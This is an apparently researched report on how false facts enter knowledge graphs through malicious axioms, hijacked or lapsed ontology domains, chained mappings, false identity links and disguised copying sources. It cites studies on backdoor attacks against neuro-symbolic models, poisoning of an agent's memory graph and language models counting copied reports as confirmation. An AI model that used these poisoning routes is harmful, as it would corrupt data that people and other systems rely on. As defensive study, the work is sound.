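FOAF's ontology, for example, states that every Person is a Spatial Thing, meaning something with a location. The reasoner accepts this axiom because the address of Person leads to FOAF's document. If another website states that every FOAF Person is an Evil Entity, the reasoner ignores that claim.

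Under the general rule, an axiom can apply to a triple only if the axiom's source has authority over at least one term that links the two. The rule applies to the four kinds of axiom above as follows.

| Axiom | The source needs authority over |
|---|---|
| Every A is a B | A |
| Anything that has relation r is a C | r |
| Anything that relation r points to is a C | r |
| A and B are the same class | A, to turn members of A into members of B; B, for the reverse |

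An ontology can therefore link its own terms to those of other ontologies, but cannot change what follows from those terms. The reasoner accepts "every Food Supplement is a Supplement" from the wholesaler, because Food Supplement is the wholesaler's term, but ignores "every Supplement is a Medicine", because Supplement is the pharmacy's. It would also ignore the batch-number axiom if the wholesaler published it, because the relation "has batch number" is the pharmacy's too.

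Hogan and colleagues report that, for FOAF's class Person, reasoning with the filter produced 64.8 times fewer statements than reasoning without it. In a later run on nine machines, the team's reasoner processed a billion triples from four million documents and derived about a billion more in three and a half hours. Polleres and colleagues estimate that the output would have been 55 times larger without the filter.

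These numbers include all the inferences that the filter removed, even true ones drawn from outside axioms. The 55-fold reduction is good evidence that the filter made web-scale reasoning computationally feasible, but only weak evidence that it made the results more accurate.

A second search engine, Sindice, instead reasoned about each document separately, using only the ontologies that the document imported or whose terms it used. A bad axiom could then affect only the documents that relied on its source. Sindice had processed more than 700 million documents this way when Polleres and colleagues wrote. However, it accepted every axiom in a document's own set of ontologies, so a document that relied on a bad ontology had no protection from it.

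### Are outside axioms a bad thing?

BIBO's best-known redefinition, which declares the FOAF and Dublin Core classes called Agent to be equivalent, was open and deliberate. According to an editorial note, people already use the two classes together, so BIBO records a widespread practice that neither original ontology had recorded. Many users would probably find the resulting inferences helpful.

An authoritative reasoner ignores BIBO's axiom completely, because BIBO has authority over neither class. When FOAF publishes the same equivalence, the reasoner infers that every FOAF Agent is a Dublin Core Agent, but not the reverse. So an axiom's effect depends on which ontology publishes it, even if the axiom is identical and true. Feeney and colleagues suggest that BIBO could have got an equivalent result by creating its own subclasses instead of redefining the other ontologies' terms.

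Importing an ontology calls for caution because it can change a class that the author already takes from somewhere else. OWL's import applies everything in the imported ontology, so an author who wants only one useful term may also import a redefinition of that class without knowing it. Feeney and colleagues compare this to a software library that changes how other libraries behave.

One contributor to the online discussion, presumably Hogan or one of his co-authors, claims "credit/blame" for the phrase "ontology hijacking". This person writes that some of the axioms the filter ignores give good inferences, and suggests asking the owners of the original ontologies to adopt them. Other ignored axioms are well meant but wrong, or work in only one application, and some could be malicious. The team had no way to tell these cases apart. The contributor opposes restricting what people may publish,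 and says that, in hindsight, they might have chosen a less pejorative term.

Others in the discussion reject the idea more firmly. One says ontology hijacking does not exist, because anyone can make statements about anything and readers can decide what to believe. Another complains that the term mixes two problems, where an axiom comes from and how much computation it takes to apply, and suspects that almost any interesting mapping between ontologies would count as hijacking.

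Both objections are reasonable for human readers, who can weigh each statement, but weaker for a reasoner that applies a stranger's axiom to millions of records before anyone has looked at the axiom. The critics are right, though, that the filter doesn't judge whether an axiom is true, which matters even more when the axiom comes from the right address.

### What authority cannot stop

The curator's false axiom would pass the authority test because it is in the pharmacy's ontology, which is where the address of "has batch number" leads. An authoritative reasoner would treat it the same way as the true axioms in the file. The test checks which document an axiom came from, but not who wrote it or whether anybody reviewed it.

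A compromised curator would pass the test for the same reason. Inside a company, the test may not distinguish anything, because a single ontology often holds all the terms and every editor works on the same file.

The effects can also reach other organisations through legitimate links. SIOC, a vocabulary for online communities, makes its class User a kind of FOAF Online Account. If FOAF's owners changed what can be inferred about an Online Account, the change would affect SIOC's users too. The contributor who claims to have coined the term "hijacking" says explicitly that it doesn't cover this case, because SIOC chose to build on FOAF. An insider at a popular ontology could therefore alter facts in many graphs without breaking any of the filter's rules.

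An outsider can get the same power by taking control of the ontology's web address. The address determines which document is authoritative, so whoever controls the server, the domain name or a redirect can choose that document. Redirects add to the risk because many vocabularies use addresses from a separate forwarding service. An attacker who could change the forwarding entry would not need access to the ontology's own website.

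Abandoned ontologies may be the easiest targets. Feeney and colleagues examined 91 ontologies and found that 11 depended on others, 14 in all, that had disappeared or that the team could not retrieve. If the pharmacy had placed its class Supplement under a class from such an ontology, and the ontology's domain registration later lapsed, a new owner of the domain could publish an axiom that everything in the missing class is a Medicine. An authoritative reasoner would then infer that Zelvat is a Medicine.

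This follows from the definition of authority, but no real takeover of this kind seems to have been reported. A dead link also doesn't mean that the domain is for sale. The team's reasoner worked from stored copies of web documents and redirects, so a takeover would not have affected it until it next collected them.

### Nobody seems to have tested this on AI systems

No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 poisons an AI system by changing an axiom. The closest is the test on the graph of computer code. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues define a knowledge graph as G = (V, E, P), where V is a set of records, E the links between them, and P their properties. This definition contains no axioms, so it doesn't cover cases where a new rule alters facts about existing records. *Making Theft Useless* (2026), which proposes that owners adulterate their own graphs to make stolen copies worthless, likewise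 describes attacks on knowledge graphs as injecting malicious triples.

The effect on an AI system would depend first on whether a reasoner runs. If the pharmacy trains an embedding model only on the triples that people entered, the batch-number axiom does not affect the model. If it also trains on inferred facts, the model receives 40,000 false classifications as positive examples. An agent that asks a graph with a reasoner whether Zelvat is a Medicine would get a "yes" in the same format as any true answer. Models often accepted planted records in the earlier experiments, but an agent that can also read the ontology might notice a strange axiom.

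*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) offers some evidence about the opposite situation, in which rules protect a model. It tests systems that combine a neural network with logical rules against targeted backdoor attacks, in which an attacker makes a model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears in the input. Across four reasoning tasks, the rules could block answers that contradicted them, but attacks could still produce answers compatible with the rules. The paper's conclusions don't cover an attacker who can also edit the rules, as the pharmacy's curator can.

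## How does joining two ontologies carry a false rule from one into the other?

The curator in the batch-number example needed the right to edit the pharmacy's ontology, but a supplier can create false medicines by editing only its own ontology if the pharmacy has already mapped its classes to the supplier's. Researchers who study joining ontologies have explained how this happens and proposed tests that can catch it. All the damage they have measured came from honest mistakes.

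### How software proposes mappings

Comparing a pharmacy's ontology of 500 classes with a supplier's ontology of 1,000 would mean checking half a million pairs, so people usually start with matching software, which proposes a much shorter list. *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies* (Dilworth, Giesteira Cotovio and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical proposal as having four parts: a term from each ontology, the relation between them, and a confidence value, usually between 0 and 1. For example, the software might propose that Supplement is the same class as Food Supplement, with confidence 0.85.

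Programs calculate this confidence in several ways. *OntoAligner-Ensemble* (Babaei Giglou, Auer and colleagues, 2026) combines three methods. The first compares the spelling of names, the second learns embeddings from the structure of the two ontologies, and the third retrieves likely partners for each class and uses a language model to judge them. It then combines their results by voting, and a selection rule turns the ranked list into final mappings, for instance by dropping pairs below a threshold or allowing each class only one partner.

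*Open Ontologies* (2026) describes a matcher that language models can use as a tool, and reports that the one-partner rule can matter more than how a program weighs its evidence. The matcher's results still depend heavily on the subject, with an F1 of 0.832 on a standard anatomy test but only 0.438 on a test about conferences.

Some matchers give the language model very little information. In *Ontology Matching with Large Language Models and Prioritized Depth-First Search* (2025), the prompt contains only the names of the two ontologies and the two classes, and asks whether the classes are equivalent. These names can't show whether a supplier uses an ordinary word in an unusual sense. *GenOM* (2025) has a model write a definition for each class first, but reports that performance is still highly sensitive to the prompt's wording.

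Different programs can also produce very different lists of mappings. Dilworth and colleagues ran several programs on eight pairs of ontologies. For a NATO data model and an ontology for mobile devices, a long-established matcher called LogMap proposed 234 mappings, while another, AML, proposed 34. When the team checked mappings by hand, between 67% and 94% of those proposed by at least two kinds of program were correct, depending on the pair of ontologies.

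Voting also loses true mappings. In the NATO and mobile-device task, LogMap proposed 199 mappings that no other matcher did, and the team judged 97% of them correct. But when the second ontology described buildings, only 5% of the mappings unique to LogMap were correct. A pharmacy can't tell which mappings are correct by counting votes, so somebody has to read the definitions.

### When a score becomes a rule

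People usually publish mappings between ontologies with similarity scores and then use them as if they were logical axioms (Rovai, 2026, *Consistency Is Not Coherence*). A score of 0.85 marks a mapping as a guess, but a reasoner works with axioms, which have no such score.

Suppose the pharmacy approves two mappings to a supplier's ontology. The first makes Supplement the same class as the supplier's OverTheCounter, and the second makes Medicine the same class as the supplier's Licensed. Both look reasonable, and at first they cause no false facts. Some months later, the supplier adds an axiom to its own ontology: "every OverTheCounter product is Licensed". The pharmacy's reasoner can now take three steps:

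1. Every Supplement is an OverTheCounter product, by the first mapping.
2. Every OverTheCounter product is Licensed, by the supplier's new axiom.
3. Every Licensed product is a Medicine, by the second mapping.

The merged ontology implies that every Supplement is a Medicine. Zelvat becomes a Medicine and, by the pharmacy's older rule, a Restricted Product. The pharmacy's curators changed nothing, and their ontology's history shows no edit.

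The supplier may have added the axiom to cause harm, or the axiom may be true under the supplier's own definitions. "Licensed" could mean that the supplier holds a sales licence for the product, and it may now hold one for everything it sells. In that case the mistake was the second mapping, which the pharmacy approved when it looked harmless.

The third step works only because the second mapping applies in both directions. If the pharmacy had recorded just "every Medicine is Licensed", the reasoner would infer only that Zelvat is Licensed. Authoritative reasoning would also block the third step if only the pharmacy had published the mapping, but the supplier could publish it too, because Licensed is the supplier's own term.

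### Two tests for a merge

A merged ontology is coherent if every class could have at least one member. A reasoner tests this by looking for classes that cannot have any under the combined axioms.

A merge is conservative if it creates no new subclass relations inside either of the original ontologies. In symbols, let O₁ be the pharmacy's ontology, O₂ the supplier's, and M the mappings. The merge violates conservativity if O₁ contains two classes A and B such that

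O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ M ⊨ A ⊑ B, although O₁ ⊭ A ⊑ B

where ⊨ means "entails" and ⊑ means "is a subclass of". For the pharmacy, A is Supplement and B is Medicine.

Which test catches the supplier's axiom depends on whether the pharmacy has declared Supplement and Medicine disjoint.

| Pharmacy's ontology | Coherence | Conservativity |
|---|---|---|
| No declared conflict | Passes | Fails, because every Supplement is now a Medicine |
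| Supplement and Medicine disjoint | Fails, because nothing can be a Supplement any more | May miss it, depending on how the software counts |

In the second case, any Supplement would have to be a Medicine, which the disjointness axiom forbids, so Supplement cannot have members. A class that cannot have members is logically a subclass of every other class, so some software leaves such classes out of the conservativity count. The pharmacy therefore needs both tests.

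Rovai writes that deployed systems usually run a weaker test, consistency, which checks only whether all the axioms could be true together. An ontology whose Supplement class cannot have any members still passes, because the axioms could all be true if no supplements existed. The contradiction appears only when the software also loads an actual supplement, such as Zelvat.

Both coherence and conservativity would have passed on the day the pharmacy approved the mappings, because the supplier had not yet added its axiom.

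### When every activity became an event

Rovai's August 2026 study applied these tests to two real ontologies, the Information Exchange Standard (IES) and the Higher Quality Data Model (HQDM). IES is a UK government vocabulary for exchanging data about people, events and places. HQDM underlies the UK's National Digital Twin, a project to connect digital models of buildings and infrastructure.

IES and HQDM both have a class called "event", but with different meanings. In IES, an event lasts for some time and has participants. In HQDM, an event is an instant with no duration, such as the moment when something starts. The HQDM class that corresponds to an IES event is "activity". LogMap mapped the two "event" classes to each other. If its mappings are read as axioms, they entail that every HQDM activity is an HQDM event, a rule not stated in HQDM. A week of repairs, for example, would count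 as an instant.

Rovai compared LogMap and its simpler version, LogMapLt, with 13 mappings he had made by hand, ten of them between classes.

| Mappings, read as axioms | Expert class pairs found | Classes newly impossible to fill | New subclass relations inside one ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogMap | 3 of 10 | 87 | 103 |
| LogMapLt | 3 of 10 | 214 | 112 |
| Expert list, each pair treated as identical | All | 100 | 218 |
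| Expert list, corrected with a reasoner | All | 0 | 0 |

The expert list did more damage than LogMap on both counts, although it avoided the mistake about events. Rovai had recorded the pairs as close matches, which carry no logical commitment, and the harm came from treating them as identical. The 100 classes included Accused, Witness and Customer, which a policing system would use constantly. The merge still passed the consistency test.

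A single mapping caused all 100. Its target, HQDM's class "participant", was one of 39 HQDM classes that were impossible to fill even before any merge. Mapping the IES class to a broader HQDM class removed the problem. This suggests that a saboteur could easily break a graph from outside by making one class in a widely used ontology impossible to fill. Nothing indicates that anybody damaged HQDM on purpose.

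To correct the list, Rovai's program first adds each mapping in one direction and runs both tests, choosing a broader target if either fails. It then tries the reverse direction and keeps it only if the tests still pass. For example, every IES Entity can safely be classed as an HQDM "individual", but the reverse would make every Arrest an Entity, because HQDM counts activities as individuals and IES keeps events separate from entities. The program produced 21 one-way axioms in about two minutes on a laptop.

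The comparison probably makes Rovai's method look better than it is. He made the expert list, designed the method that corrected it, and used a 2021 version of LogMap with its default settings. But other people's expert mappings can have similar effects. Dilworth and colleagues merged two cybersecurity ontologies using mappings they had checked by hand, and about 70% of all the classes in the result could not have any members. The figure was nearly the same for every matcher they tried, whether it proposed 17 mappings or 102. A few mappings that the matchers had in common may have caused most of the problem.

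### Repairing a bad set of mappings

Researchers knew about this problem long before 2026. An older University of Oxford study compared mappings between two large medical vocabularies. Mappings from the matcher LogMap produced 9 classes that could have no members, while those from another matcher, ServOMap, produced 48,743, or 27% of the total.

The traditional remedy is to delete a smallest set of mappings whose removal makes the merge coherent. In *Ontology Alignment Repair through Modularization and Confidence-Based Heuristics*, Santos, Faria and colleagues (2015) use confidence scores to help decide which mappings to change. In the pharmacy example, deleting either mapping would break the chain, so the supplier's axiom would have no effect on the catalogue.

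A false mapping can have a higher confidence score than a true one. The two "event" classes have identical names, while the names "event" and "activity" look unrelated, so a program that removed the less confident mapping could delete the true one and keep the false one.

Repairing coherence also doesn't ensure conservativity, so Solimando, Jiménez-Ruiz and Guerrini (2016), in *Minimizing conservativity violations in ontology alignments*, developed methods for finding and reducing the unwanted subclass relations. When Rovai gave LogMap's repair tool the ten expert class pairs, the result passed both tests. However, the tool kept all ten mappings in only one direction, including the five pairs that Rovai's method had shown could safely be identical.

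### From pairs to a network

In a follow-up, *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub*, Rovai (2026) used Open Ontologies, a matcher he also developed, to map IES to thirteen ontologies about subjects such as buildings, energy and emergencies. He then compared human review with an automatic step called certification. For each mapping, certification compares the classes above the two terms and weakens the claim if those classes don't support it, for example from "the same class" to "a subclass". It never deletes a mapping.

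The table adds up the results for the twelve ontologies that shared at least one class with IES.

| Mappings used | New subclass relations inside one ontology | Classes newly impossible to fill |
|---|---|---|
| Straight from the matcher | 526 | 97 |
| After certification only | 0 | 57 |
| After human review only | 73 | 89 |
| After both | 0 | 52 |

The 73 relations left after review came from pairs of classes that looked identical to a reviewer, but their places in the two hierarchies supported only a subclass relation. Certification misses other errors because it ignores disjointness. The matcher had mapped the general IES class Element to a class of the same name in a building ontology, where it means a building component. Certification kept this mapping, and only the reviewer rejected it.

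With both steps, eleven of the twelve merges passed both tests. The exception was HQDM, where all 52 failures came from one mapping to another class that already could not have any members.

Mappings that pass when ontologies are merged in pairs can still fail when all the ontologies are merged together. Rovai merged IES with three building ontologies after each pair had passed. Five classes in one of them, Brick, could then no longer have any members, including Basement and Rooftop. The matcher had linked Floor in the IES building vocabulary, meaning the structure people walk on, to Floor in Brick, meaning a storey. The reviewer had accepted the link, and neither ontology had an axiom against it. A third ontology in the merge, BOT, declares building components and spaces disjoint, which rules out the link.

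Another merge was contradictory even without any mappings, because two published standards conflicted. A pharmacy with several suppliers therefore has to test the whole merge, and a failure may be unrelated to the supplier ontology it just added.

### What the tests miss

A false mapping can pass both tests. In the follow-up, the mapping that treated the two "event" classes as the same passed both and remained after certification. In the earlier study, the same mistake had violated conservativity only in combination with LogMap's other mappings.

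Coherence is also weak evidence when an ontology has few disjointness axioms. IES has none, and neither do three of the thirteen ontologies that Rovai joined to it, so the coherence test had almost nothing to detect in those three merges.

The usual conservativity test can also miss a false rule because it compares only named classes. Suppose the pharmacy has also mapped "has batch number" to the supplier's "has lot number", and the supplier adds the rule "anything with a lot number is Licensed". Zelvat has batch number B17, so it becomes a Medicine. But unless an axiom requires every Supplement to have a batch number, Supplement does not become a subclass of Medicine, and the merge passes the test.

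Declaring Supplement and Medicine disjoint wouldn't make the coherence test fail either, because a supplement without a batch number could still exist. The pharmacy would find the contradiction only by running the reasoner on its product records. This follows from the definitions of the tests, and no one seems to have tested it experimentally as an attack.

This matters only to organisations that reason over the merged ontology. According to its documentation, IES is not intended for reasoning. A company that uses mappings only to translate column headings would not derive the false medicines, although anyone who later ran a reasoner on its data might.

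### What the tests cost

A strict conservativity test also rejects true knowledge. Suppose the pharmacy's curators forgot to record that every Fish Oil product is a Supplement, and the supplier's ontology has the axiom "every Fish Oil product is an OverTheCounter product". With Fish Oil and Supplement both mapped, the pharmacy would gain the missing rule. The test would report this rule just as it reports "every Supplement is a Medicine", and only a person who knows the products could tell which rule is true.

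Solimando and colleagues make an exception that keeps some of these relations. According to Rovai's follow-up, it applies to a new relation between two classes that already share a subclass. This makes sense for data entered in good faith, since such classes already overlap. But if the pharmacy listed High-Dose Vitamins under both Supplement and Medicine, the exception would let the supplier's false rule through. An insider could add a shared subclass like this before the merge.

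The test still lets people learn something from a merge, because it allows new relations between classes of different ontologies. After Rovai rejected the Floor mapping, the building merge passed both tests and still produced 290 links that nobody had written between the other ontologies. He checked eight of these links at random and found no errors.

Each supplier update requires another test because a new axiom can make an old mapping harmful. The computing time is usually short. Most of Rovai's merges took seconds, and the slowest took about seven and a half minutes. Reviewing the reports takes more work, because somebody has to decide whether each new relation is an improvement, a mistake or an attack. If the pharmacy's software reads the supplier's ontology live, a false rule can take effect before anyone runs the tests.

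### No known attacks on ontology matching

Nobody seems to have published an attack on ontology matching, whether the matching is done by traditional software or by language models. The closest research is on other kinds of matching. *High-quality Task Division for Large-scale Entity Alignment* (2022) cites a 2021 attack on software that aligns knowledge graphs in different languages. *ShadowMerge* (2026) describes an attack on an agent's memory graph, in which the attacker uses an ordinary conversation to attach a false relation to an entity that later questions will retrieve.

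The honest mistakes suggest how an attack could work. Matchers rely heavily on names, and a supplier chooses the names in its own ontology. A malicious supplier could give a class a familiar name and an unfamiliar meaning, as happened by accident with "event".

Language models can make the same mistake. Rovai gave two versions of Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, twelve mapping questions each. The standard version got six right and a version trained further on IES got seven, but both matched IES's "event" to HQDM's "event". Twelve questions are too few for a reliable error rate, and stronger models might do better. But even a strong model would lack the definitions it needs if the matcher showed it only names.

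An attacker may not need to fool the matcher. The supplier's two mappings were plausible when the pharmacy approved them, and the harmful axiom came later. *Trust in networks of ontologies and alignments* proposes that connected systems choose which others to query based on trust, because the mappings between them may be wrong. A supplier with a long record of good answers could keep that trust until its first false rule took effect.

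## What happens when records from several sources are treated as the same thing?

The supplier's false rule reached the pharmacy through mappings between classes. Once an identity link joins the pharmacy's Zelvat to the wholesaler's W-302, software treats every fact about one as a fact about the other, even though the link itself contains no rule. Identity links also affect how well supported a fact appears, because software must decide which records are about Zelvat before it can count the sources that name Zelvat's maker.

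### One link and 1,500 false pairs

Identity links work in both directions, and they chain. If W-302 is Zelvat, and Zelvat is item 88 in a hospital's catalogue, then W-302 is item 88, even if the wholesaler and the hospital have never compared catalogues. Chaining saves work because 50 identifiers for one product need only 49 links, instead of the 1,225 it would take to link every pair directly.

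Suppose 50 identifiers from various catalogues all refer to Zelvat, another 30 all refer to a prescription sedative, and every link within each group is correct. A curator then adds one false link between a Zelvat identifier and a sedative identifier. Software now treats all 80 as one product, so that single link results in 50 × 30 = 1,500 false pairs, one for each combination of a Zelvat identifier and a sedative identifier.

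The facts then spread along the same links. If every identifier came with five facts of its own, each Zelvat identifier inherits 150 facts about the sedative, and each sedative identifier inherits 250 about Zelvat. Writing them all out would produce 15,000 misplaced facts. If the ontology declares Supplement and Medicine disjoint, a reasoner will report a contradiction but won't show which of the 79 links is false.

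Some systems instead choose one identifier to represent the group and move all the facts to it. Undoing the damage then depends on whether the system kept the original records. If it didn't, deleting the false link leaves both products' facts under one identifier, and nobody can tell from the merged record which facts belong to which product.

### Finding the wrong link

Hospitals have long dealt with this problem because a patient's records may come from several databases with incomplete or mistyped identifiers. *Data linkage in medical research* distinguishes between false matches, which join the records of different people, and missed matches, which leave one person's records unlinked. According to the paper, even small amounts of error can bias research.

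Finney, Walker and colleagues (2011), in *An efficient record linkage scheme using graphical analysis for identifier error detection*, first joined records that shared an exact identifier, then split some of the resulting groups with an algorithm that looks for erroneous identifiers. In about 30 minutes, their software sorted more than 250 million health records from a large UK hospital group into 3.6 million groups, and about 99.8% of these very probably contained one patient each. The remaining 0.2% is about 7,200 groups. The groups averaged about 70 records, so a single false link between two average-sized groups would create nearly 5,000 false pairs of records.

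The shape of the network can help to find such a link. Records of one thing usually match each other in several ways, so a correct group tends to have many links running across it. In the Zelvat example, only one link joins the two halves, so it is an obvious one to check. *Identifying “problematic” clusters in record linkage using graph measures* (Stone, 2024) proposes measuring the shape of each group and training a classifier on those measures to pick out groups that mix two or more real entities. People would then have fewer groups to review by hand.

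Simpler checks help too. An Australian study, *Accuracy and completeness of patient pathways*, looked for groups with more than one death, hospital records after a death, or more than 5,000 records.

All of these methods are designed to catch honest mistakes, and an insider could get around most of them. The merged group of 80 identifiers is far too small to stand out by size. A curator can avoid creating a suspicious bottleneck by adding ten false links instead of one. And if a catalogue records only one link for each new identifier, every correct link is also a bottleneck, so the shape of the network doesn't distinguish false links from correct ones.

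Chaining doesn't always link dissimilar records. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, used software to link near-identical articles in a sample of 200,000 news stories, then joined the links into chains. Only 5% of the chains with three or more articles contained a pair too dissimilar to be linked directly, and no pair was very dissimilar. But the software applied the same strict threshold to every link, whereas a curator can add an identity link between any two things.

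### Confusing the software that proposes links

When two graphs have many thousands of entities, people usually have software propose the identity links, a task called entity alignment. The software starts from some matched pairs, learns embeddings that put the members of each pair close together, and then matches the remaining entities with their nearest neighbours in the other graph. *High-quality Task Division for Large-scale Entity Alignment* describes a common refinement, in which two entities that are each other's closest candidates are added to the matched pairs for the next round of training. A wrong pair added this way becomes evidence for more wrong pairs around it.

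Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack against Cross-lingual Knowledge Graph Alignment*, attacked three models of this kind. Their attacker leaves the matched pairs alone and adds and deletes triples in both graphs. In symbols, the attacker looks for changes that

maximise L(Â₁, Â₂), subject to |Âₖ − Aₖ| ≤ Δ for each graph k

where Aₖ records which entities in graph k are connected, Âₖ is the same record after the attack, L is the model's matching error, and Δ is the number of changes allowed. The method also moves the attacked entities into crowded regions, where many others have similar connections. This makes the right partner harder to pick out, and is meant to make the changes harder to notice.

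The tests used versions of DBpedia in English and three other languages. Each of the three language pairs had 15,000 known matches, 30% of which were used for training. The attack changed 5% of the triples, or roughly 20,000 for the Chinese and English graphs together. The table shows how often a model ranked the correct match first.

| Model | Chinese–English | Japanese–English | French–English |
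|---|---|---|---|
| AttrGNN | 0.796 → 0.497 | 0.783 → 0.579 | 0.919 → 0.643 |
| RNM | 0.841 → 0.525 | 0.872 → 0.618 | 0.938 → 0.644 |
| REA | 0.792 → 0.538 | 0.799 → 0.621 | 0.812 → 0.681 |

Accepting AttrGNN's first choice every time in the Chinese–English test would produce about 5,300 false identity links out of 10,500, up from about 2,100 without an attack. REA is designed to withstand bad data but did only slightly better than the others, probably because it looks for wrong links between the two graphs, while the attack changes triples inside each graph.

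These numbers support only limited conclusions. The comparison includes seven other attacks but no random changes, so we can't tell how much damage 20,000 careless edits would have done. The 2019 method for attacking embeddings already brought AttrGNN down to 0.603 on the Chinese–English test. The French results also contain an error. AttrGNN's mean reciprocal rank before the attack is given as 0.91, but it can't be lower than the rate of first places on the same test, which is given as 0.919.

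The claim that the changes are unnoticeable is also weak. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing two or three connections per attacked entity, but entities in these graphs average only 2.3 to 2.9 triples each. Anyone who looked at such an entity would find most of its entry altered.

The attack is also poorly suited to a curator. It requires edits to both graphs and access to the trained model, and it lowers overall accuracy rather than producing a specific false match. A curator with the right to add identity links can merge Zelvat with the sedative by entering the link directly.

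### Five sources against three

Suppose the pharmacy now merges eight catalogues, all of which correctly identify Zelvat. Three suppliers checked the packaging independently and list Norvane as the maker. A fourth lists the false maker, and the other four catalogues contain copies of its entry. The pharmacy's software counts five sources for the false maker and three for Norvane.

Assume that only these two firms are possible, that both are equally likely at the start, and that each source is right 80% of the time. A source is then four times as likely to list the right maker as the wrong one (0.8 / 0.2), so each independent source multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 4. If the software counts all eight as independent, the odds for the false maker are

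4⁵ : 4³ = 16 : 1

If it counts the five matching entries as one source, the odds for Norvane are

4³ : 4¹ = 16 : 1

The same eight entries therefore support opposite conclusions with equal confidence. Two copies would have produced a tie, and each further copy multiplies the odds in favor of the false claim by 4 without adding evidence.

Sources can also be partly dependent, for instance when two catalogues use the same faulty data sheet for some products. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a standard formula for numerical measurements. If the errors of k sources all have the same spread and a correlation of ρ with each other, the sources are worth

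k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Five thermometers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent thermometers.

A false identity link can produce false corroboration even when no source has copied another. If the pharmacy's software has merged Zelvat with the sedative, every catalogue that correctly lists the sedative's maker counts as evidence for the wrong maker of Zelvat. These catalogues are independent and accurate, so a search for copied or careless sources will find nothing wrong with them.

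### Detecting copies by their mistakes

Sources that copy from others rarely say so, but they do repeat the same mistakes. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a way to detect copying from these shared mistakes. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two independent sources often agree on the right answer but seldom on the same wrong one.

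Let ε be the chance that a source is wrong, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the chance that a copier took a given value from the other source instead of finding it independently. The probability that two sources give the same wrong answer is

- ε²/n if they are independent, and
- εc + (1 − c)ε²/n if one copies from the other.

With the values the team used for its real data (ε = 0.2, n = 100, c = 0.8), these come to 0.0004 and 0.16. One shared mistake raises the odds of copying by a factor of about 400, compared with only 1.2 for one shared right answer. The method is much weaker for yes-or-no facts, where a shared mistake raises the odds about fourfold because there is only one possible wrong answer.

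The detector uses wrong answers to find the copiers, but it can't determine which answers are wrong without first identifying the copiers. It therefore starts with rough estimates of both and recalculates each from the other until the estimates stop changing.

A source that copies still gets a small vote, because it may have found some values itself. Suppose the software compares the pharmacy's catalogues across many products and becomes certain that the five are copies of each other. With c = 0.8, their votes count as 1, 0.2, 0.04 and so on. They total about 1.25, against 3 for Norvane.

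Dong and colleagues tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops. They used it to find who wrote each book and compared the results with the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Books with the right authors |
|---|---|
| One vote per shop | 71% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy, ignoring copying | 79% |
| Copies discounted | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with similar author lists supporting each other | 89% |

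When the team held a simple vote among only the ten most-copied shops, it got 58% of the books right, so being copied was not a sign of quality. The method marked 508 pairs of shops as probably dependent, but the paper reports no check on whether these shops had copied from each other. The improvement in the author lists is good evidence that the method is useful, but only indirect evidence that it identifies copiers correctly.

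### Copiers who look independent

The same paper simulates an attack in which one leader and its copiers try to replace a true value, held by 25 other sources, with a false one. If the copiers copy everything, even 1,000 of them fail, because the detector counts them as almost a single source.

The defence fails when the copiers disguise themselves. If the leader is wrong about half of the other questions and the copiers fill in half of their other values at random, six falsifiers can change one answer. If the leader is right about everything else and the copiers copy 80% of their other values from it, four are enough. The method still makes it hard for these accurate falsifiers to change many answers, since changing five takes more than 700 of them. But groups of the half-random kind could falsify 50 values with no more than 100 sources.

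*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that most methods for weighing sources assume a source is equally likely to be right about everything. A supplier that is truthful about 10,000 products and lies about Zelvat violates that assumption, and its accurate record gives the lie extra weight. Insiders pose the same risk because they typically have a long record of correct entries.

Other researchers have attacked the weighing itself. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied methods that combine numerical answers from many workers, much as a pharmacy might combine suppliers' figures for a storage temperature. One of these methods takes a weighted average for each question and then sets each worker's weight to

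w = log(total distance of all workers' answers from the averages / distance of this worker's answers)

and repeats the two steps. A worker who stays near the consensus on most questions therefore gets more influence on the rest. The attacker adds malicious workers and calculates the answers that will move the chosen averages furthest. In the strongest version, the attacker can see everyone else's answers. In a weaker one, the attacker sees only some of them, perhaps through bribery or stolen credentials.

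In one test, 38 workers had rated the sentiment of 700 documents on a scale from −100 to 100. When 10% of the workers were malicious, the average error rose to 93.69. The paper uses squared distances in its experiments. If this figure is also squared, the typical shift was only about ten points on the 200-point scale.

Fang and colleagues propose two defences and report that both reduce the error substantially. The first estimates how strongly each worker affects the result and removes suspicious workers. The second divides the workers into groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages. With three groups, the median can stay close to the correct value even if one average is badly wrong, but an attacker who gets a source into two of the groups can still shift it.

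An attacker may not need to see the other sources. A 2022 survey, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, describes an attack on TruthFinder, a well-known method for weighing sources. The attacking software uses only the attacker's own data and TruthFinder's published answers, and it learns from each attempt.

### When a language model counts the copies

A language model given several records also has to determine how much each one adds. Metales and colleagues gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, so that the answers could not have come from training. The table shows the share of claims each model accepted as true.

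| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Copies, with a note that they share one source | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| phi4 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, clearly treated copies of a report as confirmation. For the Gemini models, the increase in acceptance from one report to three copies was too small to be statistically significant, and Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report. More copies did not always increase acceptance, and Llama's rate fell to 0.44 with ten copies. The models accepted true claims about invented people about as often as false ones, so they were responding to how the evidence looked and had no other way to judge it.

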